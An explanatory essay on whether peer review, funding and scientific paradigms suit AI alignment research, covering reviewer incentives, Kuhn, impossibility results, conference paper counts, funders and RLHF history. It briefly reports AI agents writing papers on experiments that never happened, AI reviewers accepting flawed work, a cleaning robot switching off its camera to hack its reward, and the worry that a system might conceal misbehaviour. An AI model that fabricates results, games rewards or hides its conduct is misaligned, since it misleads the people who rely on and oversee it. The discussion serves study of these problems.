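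Liu and colleagues describe an adversarial test in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of them. Some of these reviewers flagged the problem but still recommended acceptance. In an audit of AI-run research, judgements based on the manuscript alone were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when the auditor could also see records of how the system had done the work. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human reviewers tended to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o did not. That fits poorly with Boudreau and colleagues' result, although they measured novelty by new pairs of keywords rather than by people's ratings. If human and AI reviewers generally differ in this way, leaving reviews to AI would put unusual work at a disadvantage.

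Liu and colleagues model this worry as a game. Authors can write safe papers designed to get accepted, or do exploratory work that takes more effort. Reviewers can read carefully, or skim for superficial signs of quality. Over time, authors and reviewers copy whichever strategies are more successful.

In the worked example, an author gains 1 from an acceptance but loses 0.1 by writing a safe paper or 0.2 by writing an exploratory one. Careful reviewers accept 45 percent of safe papers and 65 percent of exploratory ones, while reviewers who skim accept 65 percent of safe papers and 45 percent of exploratory ones. If every reviewer is careful, an exploratory paper yields an average net gain of 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, and a safe one yields 0.35. If a quarter of reviews are skimmed, both yield 0.40, and if more are skimmed, safe papers yield more. More safe papers also mean more work for reviewers,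 so skimming saves them more time. In the example, skimming becomes the better choice for reviewers when over half of authors write safe papers.

A research community in this model ends up in one of two stable states. In the first, authors explore and reviewers read carefully, and each group makes the other's choice worthwhile. In the second, authors stick to safe work and reviewers skim. Nobody in the second state gains by changing alone, because an exploratory author meets reviewers who miss the point, and a careful reviewer spends extra time on routine papers. Which state a community reaches depends on where it starts and how quickly each group adjusts. Both states accept 65 percent of papers, so the conference's acceptance rate wouldn't show which one it is in.

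In the example, the accepted work is worth 40 percent less in the second state, but only because Liu and colleagues set the value of a safe paper at 0.6 of an exploratory one. If they had set it at 1.2, the second state would be better. They chose all the inputs for illustration and present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference. The model is useful mainly for showing that sensible people could get stuck in the second state and that a modest reform might not get them out. With these inputs, the second state remains stable until independent careful audits cover more than three-quarters of papers.

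### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth believes that his own field is already stuck. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He thinks they choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving those problems is necessary to prevent disaster.

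Wentworth imagines two new graduates with short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, feels encouraged and applies for more money. Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to the main problem, but funders can easily count Bob's results, while his contribution to the main problem is very hard to measure. In Wentworth's scenario, after enough rounds of funding, nearly everyone left in the field is doing work like Bob's.

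Wentworth doesn't think funding explains everything. His third character, Carol, notices that a system able to tamper with its sensors could hide its faults, so nobody would know what to fix. She briefly wonders how to do without trustworthy sensors, can't see where to begin, and turns to an easier version of the problem, finding reasons to prefer it only afterwards. Wentworth also suspects that companies choose experts who suit their plans, since an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer an adviser whose theory allows it.

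To fix this, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical range of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

The selection argument is plausible and consistent with the NIH and HHMI evidence, but it explains only why researchers concentrate on tractable problems. Those could also be the right problems, as Wentworth acknowledges. He assumes they aren't, refers readers to earlier essays for the reasons, and doesn't count how many researchers work on each problem.

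### Why doesn't somebody just pay Alice?

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes three ways a society can leave an obvious improvement undone. The people who decide may gain nothing from it. The people who would act may be unable to get information they can trust. Or several groups may have to change at the same time, so that whoever goes first ends up worse off and achieves nothing.

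One of Yudkowsky's examples concerns his wife, who had severe winter depression that the usual light boxes didn't relieve. He looked for studies of using far more light and found none, so he hung more than a hundred LED bulbs in their home and reported that it seemed to help. One household's experience can't show that the treatment works, but his point was that the idea was obvious and cheap to test, and medical researchers had apparently not tested it.

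Alignment could get stuck in the third way. A researcher working on a neglected question needs a grant, but the funder can't judge the question, so it looks at her publications. Journals prefer work that their reviewers know how to evaluate, and universities hire people who have published in those journals. If a funder ignored publications and supported her for three years, she might still fail to get a job afterwards. An editor who wanted to publish her strange paper would find few people able to review it. Liu and colleagues' second state is a simple mathematical model of this trap.

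The HHMI results suggest that Yudkowsky's argument is too gloomy about rich funders. HHMI changed the terms for a few dozen scientists on its own, without first having to reform NIH, and they seem to have taken more risks as a result. But it relied on the ordinary system to find these people, since it looked for scientists who already had NIH money and an important paper of their own. Somebody who wants to fund Alice has less to go on, because for several years it is hard to distinguish a researcher who is confused because the problem is deep from one who is just confused.

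### In defence of streetlights and referees

Some of the people Wentworth's essay described were hostile to it. One LessWrong reviewer later judged it harmful on balance and wrote that Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a correct decision to work where progress is possible. Another reviewer objected to the essay's "armchair psychologizing" about opponents.

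A third reviewer liked the essay, including the part about Carol, but questioned the assumption that alignment researchers should aim at one big problem. This reviewer thought that people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, and that the field might do better to seek a deep scientific understanding. This view is close to a defence of ordinary practice, though it depends on funders leaving such people alone.

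The alignment researcher Leo Gao pointed out that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably, and that a few people do good work anyway. If so, a large number of Bobs doesn't show that a field is failing. He compared alignment with the history of language models, where critics used to say that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and so were no progress towards intelligence. These critics were confident that they knew which research addressed the real problem, and they were largely wrong. This is a good reason to distrust Wentworth's verdict on Bob. It is a weaker defence of peer review, because Gao also recalls that many academics disliked GPT-2 and that hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale. OpenAI, which had produced both, could continue without the academics' approval.

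Wentworth answered that the amount of bad work worried him less than its success, since the weakest ideas seemed to spread best. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. He said that field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as people seem to have. This is surprisingly hopeful about an eventual solution, although he expects one to come too late.

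Other critics think that the theoretical work Wentworth admires needs more outside checking. Experiments can show Bob that he is wrong, but a theorist can spend years on elegant mathematics without learning whether it applies to any real system. One reader quoted Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, as saying that people reason badly in long abstract chains when they don't regularly check them against reality. Another, whom MIRI had once supported, said that it had made important progress but had been something of an echo chamber and had paid too little attention to earlier research.

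Academic standards are a partial defence against this. To publish, a researcher has to define her terms, learn what others have tried, and make a claim definite enough for a stranger to criticise. Alice may have learned something profound in her few months, or she may have made a mistake in the second week. If she never writes up her work for a sceptical reader, neither she nor her funder will find out which. The NeurIPS committees often disagreed, but they judged papers better than chance. A paper that one committee rejected had about a 15 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with roughly even odds for a paper that the first had accepted.

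A funder can have work reviewed sceptically without imposing short deadlines. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute requires its scientists to defend their work in person before a panel of eminent outside experts, but usually only once every five years, and they submit only five papers. This suits biology, where reviewers mostly agree on what a good result looks like.

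## Is alignment the kind of problem that ordinary research can take up?

Biologists mostly agree on what a good result looks like because they have all learned from the same theories, instruments and classic experiments. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called such a shared framework a "paradigm" and used "normal science" to mean research within one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them.

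Kuhn meant the word "puzzle" literally. Someone who buys a jigsaw knows that the pieces fit together, so if she can't finish it, the fault is hers. But suppose the box contains random pieces from two jigsaws. They may not fit together, so her failure doesn't test her skill, and Kuhn wouldn't call the task a puzzle. He thought many urgent problems were like the mixed box. A cure for cancer and a lasting peace, he wrote, "are often not puzzles at all, largely because they may not have any solution".

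Scientists working within a paradigm have good reason to persist with problems they have failed to solve. Eighteenth-century astronomers repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some suggested changing the law of gravity. But astronomers generally kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it. Kuhn thought normal science seems to progress so fast partly because scientists concentrate on problems like this, which only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. They tend to dismiss other problems as metaphysics, as another discipline's business, or as not worth the time.

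If Kuhn is right, science's record of solving problems is weaker evidence about alignment than it looks. Scientists chose many of those problems because they looked solvable, whereas people want alignment solved because they need it. Still, Kuhn said only that problems such as curing cancer or securing lasting peace may have no solution, and cancer research has gone better than his example suggests. Researchers have broken cancer into thousands of smaller questions that make good puzzles, such as which mutation drives a tumour and which molecule blocks the resulting protein, though nobody has done the same for lasting peace.

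### When can outsiders steer a science?

In the 1970s, a group at a Max Planck institute in Starnberg asked when a society can direct research towards its own goals. Gernot Böhme and his colleagues called this "finalization", from the Latin word for purpose, and tied it largely to what they called theoretical maturity. *Finalization in science* (1983), a collection of the group's essays in English, divides the life of a science into three phases. In the first, researchers can experiment on whatever problem a hospital or ministry brings them, but they have no theory strong enough to organise the field or help them choose the next experiment. In the second, they have a paradigm and choose their problems from the gaps in it. In the third, the basic theory is more or less complete, and outsiders can ask for extensions of it that serve their purposes.

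Fluid mechanics, one of the group's case studies, fits this pattern well. Physicists had the basic equations by the 1840s, and in the twentieth century aircraft designers needed a theory of the thin layer of air next to a wing, and got one. If alignment is still in the first phase, a large organised effort might produce many experiments in no particular order. In that case, it would be better to wait until somebody understands neural networks. This is a reason to support ordinary curiosity-driven research, but not to expect quick results from it.

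The thesis caused a bitter debate in Germany, mostly because critics feared that governments would use it to control science. Some also doubted that any theory is ever complete in the sense the thesis requires. A simpler objection is that people often build useful things without a mature theory. Jenner had a working vaccine long before anyone knew what a virus was, and companies built chatbots without knowing why they work so well. But neither Jenner nor the companies could predict when their methods would stop working. Alignment researchers need such predictions more than most engineers do, because their methods have to work on systems that don't exist yet.

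### Does alignment need a paradigm?

Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed list of problems, no standard methods and no common idea of progress. One of Kuhn's examples shows why this matters. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light has to use established optical theory to show that its readings are wavelengths. Otherwise his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing. A researcher who devises an honesty score for language models can't do the equivalent, because there is no accepted theory of what honesty in a network consists of.

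Some people conclude that alignment must become a normal science before large numbers of ordinary researchers can make much difference. One commenter guessed that a demanding new field takes 30 to 40 years to become one, because a younger generation has to grow up and criticise the founders. The commenter thought alignment was then 10 to 15 years old, so it would need another 15 to 30.

People who want a paradigm disagree about how to get one. John Wentworth has advised researchers in a field without one to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts and tools to one another. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn, who wrote that an approach gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. On Kwa's reading, people adopt an approach after it has produced something impressive, and long explanations are no substitute for such results.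 Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau take very different approaches, and Kwa suggests finding a problem that all five would consider important and solving it by whatever method you believe in.

This is encouraging for ordinary practice, which is supposed to reward good results. But it works only if the camps can recognise one another's successes, and few results in alignment count as progress to everyone. A participant in one discussion of the subject proposed looking at results from several years ago that researchers now consider progress and checking how highly they rated them at the time, using citations or online votes as a rough guide. If early opinion proved a poor predictor, a paradigm based on it could be wrong, and a field may take a long time to abandon a wrong paradigm.

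Others think Kuhn is the wrong guide altogether. He wrote mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, such as physics, where people can disagree about what would count as an explanation. Alignment researchers are trying to build a safe and useful AI system. On this view, they largely agree about the goal and are confused only about how to reach it. This view has some merit, but the researchers' competing definitions of alignment suggest that they agree less about the goal once they have to define it.

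The same critics add that Kuhn's stages rest on his own historical cases, and that a science of AI agents may resemble biology more than physics, with few simple laws and a lot of detail. They also point out that until recently there were no capable artificial agents to study. If that was the main obstacle, the field could mature much faster now. Interpretability researchers may already be helping it do so, since they can examine the inside of a real network and test their ideas on it.

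### From worries to research problems

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalls that researchers often insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues. Some of their colleagues were already trying to make the long-term issues respectable. That June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems that a machine learning researcher could start on at once. Its six authors included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) explained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that the group wanted to ground it in real machine learning research.

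They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate them:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its camera.
- Scalable supervision: its owner can't inspect every object it wants to throw away.
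- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket, an example that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and now has to clean a factory.

Every item on the list is something a student could write a paper about. But the third is narrower than the worry behind it. Amodei and colleagues describe an objective that is impractical to evaluate frequently. The robot's owner could check any particular object if she had the time. People who worry about systems that outperform their checkers have in mind work that nobody could evaluate, even with unlimited time and resources. Methods for stretching a small amount of good supervision may help with that, but they need some good supervision to start from. Treating failures as accidents also draws attention away from the possibility that a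 system understands what its developers want and conceals that it is doing something else.

### The vase in detail

The vase example shows how a vague worry becomes a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. One remedy is to take points away whenever the robot breaks something, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that a complicated environment contains too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to list. Researchers therefore looked for a general rule.

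*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small simulated worlds for testing such rules. In the one for side effects, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a box is in the way. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The short route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a longer route leaves it where the agent could push it back. The agent receives a visible reward for reaching the goal quickly. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that takes into account what happens to the box.

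Suppose that reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses one point, and the short route takes five steps while the long one takes seven. The visible reward is then 45 for the short route and 43 for the long one, so a well-trained agent takes the short route and traps the box. The two standard learning algorithms that the researchers tested did roughly this. Both became good at earning the visible reward but failed on the hidden score, unsurprisingly, since nothing in either algorithm dealt with side effects.

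If the agent loses ten points for any change it can't undo, the short route drops to 35 and the agent takes the long one. This solves the puzzle on the grid, but in a real home the same rule would give the robot a reason to stop its owner from eating her dinner, because eating can't be undone. A researcher could repair this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that changes made by people don't count. But the robot would still be penalized for removing a wine stain, which is also irreversible, even though that is its job. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* concludes that an agent has to know the value of everything around it relative to the importance of its task. After much useful work, the researcher therefore still has to ask what people care about.

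Another method, inverse reward design, makes a little more progress by treating the reward as incomplete. If the designers didn't consider vases when they wrote the reward, the lack of a penalty for breaking them isn't evidence that breaking them is acceptable, so a cautious robot can avoid vases. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* reports that the method prevents side effects to some degree.

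The researchers could measure progress on the grid because they already knew the right answer and had written it into the hidden score. They could also see the whole grid at once. If an AI system designs a drug, its developers have no hidden score to check its work against, and the drug may have side effects that nobody knows how to look for.

### Safety as ordinary machine learning

Hendrycks went further in 2022 with *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays written with Thomas Woodside. They argued that safety researchers should work as machine learning researchers do, by breaking a distant goal into small experiments, measuring the results and convincing anonymous reviewers. They knew that conferences and citation counts have faults, but pointed out that the machine learning community had produced programs that predict how proteins fold and others that beat the best human poker players.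 They thought it could make similar progress on honesty, resistance to seeking power, the detection of unexpected behaviour and adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and other colleagues also published a broader list of problems, which, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, included monitoring and the effects of AI on wider systems.

Hendrycks and Woodside offered their approach as a complement to more theoretical work, which they thought had made little progress and couldn't take on many researchers. They also wanted anyone proposing a safety method to show by measurement that it doesn't make models generally more capable, since otherwise a large safety field could bring dangerous systems closer. Ordinary researchers don't do this, and the rule is sensible but hard to follow. Training on human ratings taught chatbots to follow instructions but also made them far more useful, so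 a researcher following the rule might not have pursued it.

The programme depends on problems that people can study with current models, as Hendrycks and Woodside recommended. That leaves out problems that appear only in stronger systems. A reader of *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, the third essay in the series, asked why safety methods developed for systems that people build and understand should apply to an intelligence greater than their own. The reader added that most of those methods involve a more capable body controlling a less capable one, whereas people would have to control an advanced AI more capable than themselves. Good benchmark results on current models would not settle either point.

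### Which values?

Neither list of problems settles whose wishes a robot should follow when the people in the house disagree. That question belongs largely to moral philosophy. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that philosophers have made many kinds of progress but have converged on true answers to the big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have.

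Chalmers's main evidence is a 2009 survey of about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, of whom about 47 percent replied. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60 percent support. In moral theory, 26 percent favoured deontology, which is built on duties, 24 percent consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18 percent virtue ethics, which starts from good character. He also compares the problems that Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's 23 problems and partly solved seven more, while philosophers have not reached general agreement on any of Russell's.

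Chalmers blames philosophers' failure to agree mainly on how easily they can reject a premise. Suppose someone argues that an assistant should give people what they would want if they were fully informed, that a fully informed novelist would want honest criticism, and therefore that the assistant should criticise his novel. A person who dislikes the conclusion can reply that what matters is what the novelist wants now. That reply denies the first premise, and no experiment or proof will force her to accept it. Philosophers on both sides usually end up with more sophisticated versions of the views they started with.

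AI developers may not need to wait for the correct moral theory, which could take a very long time to find. An assistant mostly deals with particular cases, and people who disagree about theory often agree about those. In the same survey, 68 percent of philosophers said they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 8 percent said they wouldn't. Chalmers also notes that philosophers now agree on some moral questions, such as whether all people are equal, because society has come to agree on them.

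Parts of the question may also leave philosophy and become ordinary research, as physics and psychology did. Economists, for example, have long studied how to combine conflicting preferences. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
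- The group's order of two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.
- No one person always gets their way.

Democracies hold elections anyway, using rules that break at least one of the conditions.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some people think that computer science has proved alignment impossible. They usually rely on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936, which is that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. His argument goes roughly like this:

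1. Suppose that there is such a program, called T.
2. Write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and asks T whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If T answers "it stops", D runs forever, and if T answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whatever T predicts about D is wrong, so T can't exist.

Turing's argument also rules out a perfect safety checker, such as one that reads the code of any AI system and always reports correctly whether the system will ever delete its user's files. If such a checker existed, it could be used to tell whether any program P that doesn't touch those files ever stops. One could build a system that runs P and deletes the files if P stops, then run the checker on that system. The system deletes the files exactly when P stops, so a correct report about the files would also show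 whether P stops. Turing's argument shows that nothing can do this for every such program. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a general version that covers practically any question about what a program will do.

The result rules out a test that gives the right answer for every possible system. A complete solution to alignment has to cover only the systems that people build, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a solution. For example, a checker that outputs "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" is possible, and a company could release only the systems labeled "safe".

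Mathematicians face the same limitation. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but a program such as Lean can check a proof written in its language. Developers could likewise design a system and its proof of safety together, as programmers have done for conventional software. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years.

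For neural networks, size is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. If a chatbot's developers limit the length of its answers, they could in principle check its reply to every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible 100-fragment prompts, so a proof has to use the structure of the network to cover many inputs at once. Researchers at Stanford managed this in 2017 for some experimental networks that help drones avoid collisions, but each had 300 artificial neurons, compared with millions in a large language model.

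Developers might get further by proving things about the ordinary software around the model. For instance, they could prove that an AI agent can't delete a file without a person's permission, whatever its network computes. Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't protect anyone from bad advice about a drug. Proving that advice is good would require a formal definition of good advice, which nobody has.

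## Who does alignment research now, and who pays for it?

Research on these problems has grown rapidly at the main machine learning conferences since 2020, mostly after 2023. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers among the 69,290 that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

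Ordinary scientific practice seems to be taking up alignment, judging by the safety papers at these conferences, though not all of those papers are about alignment and many alignment researchers never submit there. Much of the money and some of the main ideas have come from people who set out to solve alignment specifically.

### What the conference papers are about

Silva examined how far AI safety research deals with harm to Black people and found that no safety paper named Black communities in its abstract. The study used the frontier developers' own frameworks to define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and catastrophe.

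A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. It first put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, or none of these. Following instructions to keep doubtful cases, it kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research. A related model then judged how central safety was to each of these papers and dropped those that mentioned it only in passing, which left 2,182 over the six years.

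A model from a different family agreed with 85 percent of the second-pass decisions, but about three-quarters of the papers passed, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. One of the study's authors then examined 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 96. Errors like these could shift the totals but could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

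The definition might explain some of the rise, though. A paper about fooling an image classifier counts as reliability research, while a similar paper about tricking a chatbot can count as safety research. As machine learning moved from narrow models to chatbots, some researchers probably became safety researchers without changing what they do.

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
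| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Model organisms | 3 | 0.1% |
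| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 181 | 8.3% |

Red-teaming papers mostly study how a user can get a model to break its developers' rules. This work is useful, but developers learn little from it about what the model will do when nobody is tricking it. Interpretability may prove essential to alignment, or it may mainly help people debug their products. Alignment training and scalable oversight, the topics closest to alignment as defined here, together account for 511 papers, or 23 percent of the safety papers and 0.7 percent of all papers the conferences accepted. Scalable oversight, which deals most directly with systems that outperform their checkers, accounts for about one accepted paper in 600.

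### Work that skips the conferences

The two papers on control can't fairly represent the work on that topic. Control means using a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave, and Redwood Research has built much of its programme around control. Much of this work appears on company websites, on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field largely to Yudkowsky's work at MIRI. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says most academics long considered it "very fringe". Its members built their own training programmes, found their own donors and published for one another. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conference takes about three months, which he considers far too long when models change so quickly. Krueger says researchers outside universities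 tell him they don't publish at conferences because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are busy with other things.

These researchers avoid the reviewers who give novel proposals low scores, but they also lose the benefit of a sceptical stranger. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods that universities already had. Another group of critics compares studies of scheming in AI models with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, whose failures they think the field could repeat. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that all of them already expected dangerous AI. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. (Coefficient Giving, a foundation that pays for much of this world, is also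 Transformer's main funder, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.)

The separation is weakening somewhat. Applications to the MATS training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says universities have no shortage of interested students.

### Who pays

Governments pay for most basic research in universities, but the biggest outside funder of alignment research appears to be Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These totals are self-reported and cover a good deal besides alignment.

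Coefficient Giving approves grants very differently from a research council. A typical grant needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. When the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. A funder like this can support someone like Wentworth's Alice, who has no results to show a panel. But if a few staff members share a mistaken idea of what matters, there may be nobody with a comparable budget to correct them.

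In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, up to $160 million, to a new non-profit called Resolution. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, previously a researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind and chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that it gets $108 million outright and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The money is meant to let Resolution work at closer to the pace of AI companies, with salaries well above academic ones. It is betting mainly on theory and automation.

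Resolution fits the definition of a dedicated effort about as well as any organisation in the field, but for now it has only one funder. Adam Gleave's research group FAR.AI is less dependent on a single funder, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several donors behind its commitments for 2025.

The UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, is closer to ordinary scientific practice. Researchers propose their own projects and experts judge them, but every project has to be about alignment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and led to 60 grants. One grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and another to researchers at Stanford who want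 to make the results of training easier to predict. Individual grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

More than nine in ten applicants were turned away, so a shortage of willing academics doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, although some applicants presumably adapted existing plans to fit the money. The whole project has £27 million, including contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners, and Resolution's grant is nearly five times as large.

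National research councils have played a smaller part. UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's councils, is a partner in the Alignment Project. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds unusually risky research, has its own programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification and abstract mathematics, the kind of work that might one day yield a safety guarantee.

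In the United States, the National Science Foundation and a federal standards agency gave $20 million to a university consortium on trustworthy AI. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) lists the consortium's latest projects, on topics such as safer drones, public trust and how local governments can handle AI policy. These projects are worthwhile, but they aren't alignment research in the sense used here. A second $20 million National Science Foundation programme was more closely related to alignment, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of it.

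In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, a field that overlaps with alignment but is wider. Nvidia says part of it will go to an Oxford laboratory whose systems learn and adapt alongside people, a University College London group working on new open-source designs, and robotics safety at Imperial College. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own.

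Governments have become important funders of alignment research, but private donors probably still pay for more of the work outside companies. Before 2023 governments gave the field very little. Since then, eight government bodies in Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and the EU have announced about $340 million. More than two-thirds of that is British money, and the largest part of it is the starting budget of what became the UK AISI, whose main work has been testing models. A list of individual grants would show governments overtaking private donors, but such lists miss a lot of private giving. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 alone is slightly more than the eight bodies' total for all years.

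Even the largest of these sums is small compared with spending on AI itself. Five technology companies now invest well over $500 billion a year, more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Coefficient Giving's billion would be at most 0.2 percent of that. The comparison is crude, since the companies don't spend all of that money on AI, and it leaves out their own alignment spending, which they don't publish. But correcting for both would have to change the ratio enormously to make the two sums comparable.

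More money may be coming, much of it from the success of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations depends on two companies selling shares to the public. The OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $130 billion in March 2026. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, community programmes and AI risks, after giving away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies may hesitate to fund research that could lead to a halt in development. Money isn't the only current limit, though. Coefficient Giving says it is mainly short of staff, and Shah says his team at Google DeepMind is mainly short of people to implement its ideas.

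### Where two of the main methods came from

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. University researchers had the basic idea first. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas described a program that learned Tetris from a person who praised or criticised its moves. But judging every move takes a person far too long when a system needs millions of moves to learn.

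In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a way round this:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts the person's choices.
3. The system trains against the reward model's scores, which cost almost nothing to produce.
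4. The person compares some new clips, and the reward model improves.

If the scores of two clips are r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>B</sub></sup>). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Over the next few years OpenAI applied the method to language models, and it became a standard part of making a chatbot.

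"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million that year. Google already owned DeepMind. Several members of the team had joined because they wanted to make advanced AI safe. They would have been unusual in an ordinary university department or company, but they relied on research from both. For instance, the formula they used to learn from people's preferences comes from a 1952 paper by two statisticians on ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

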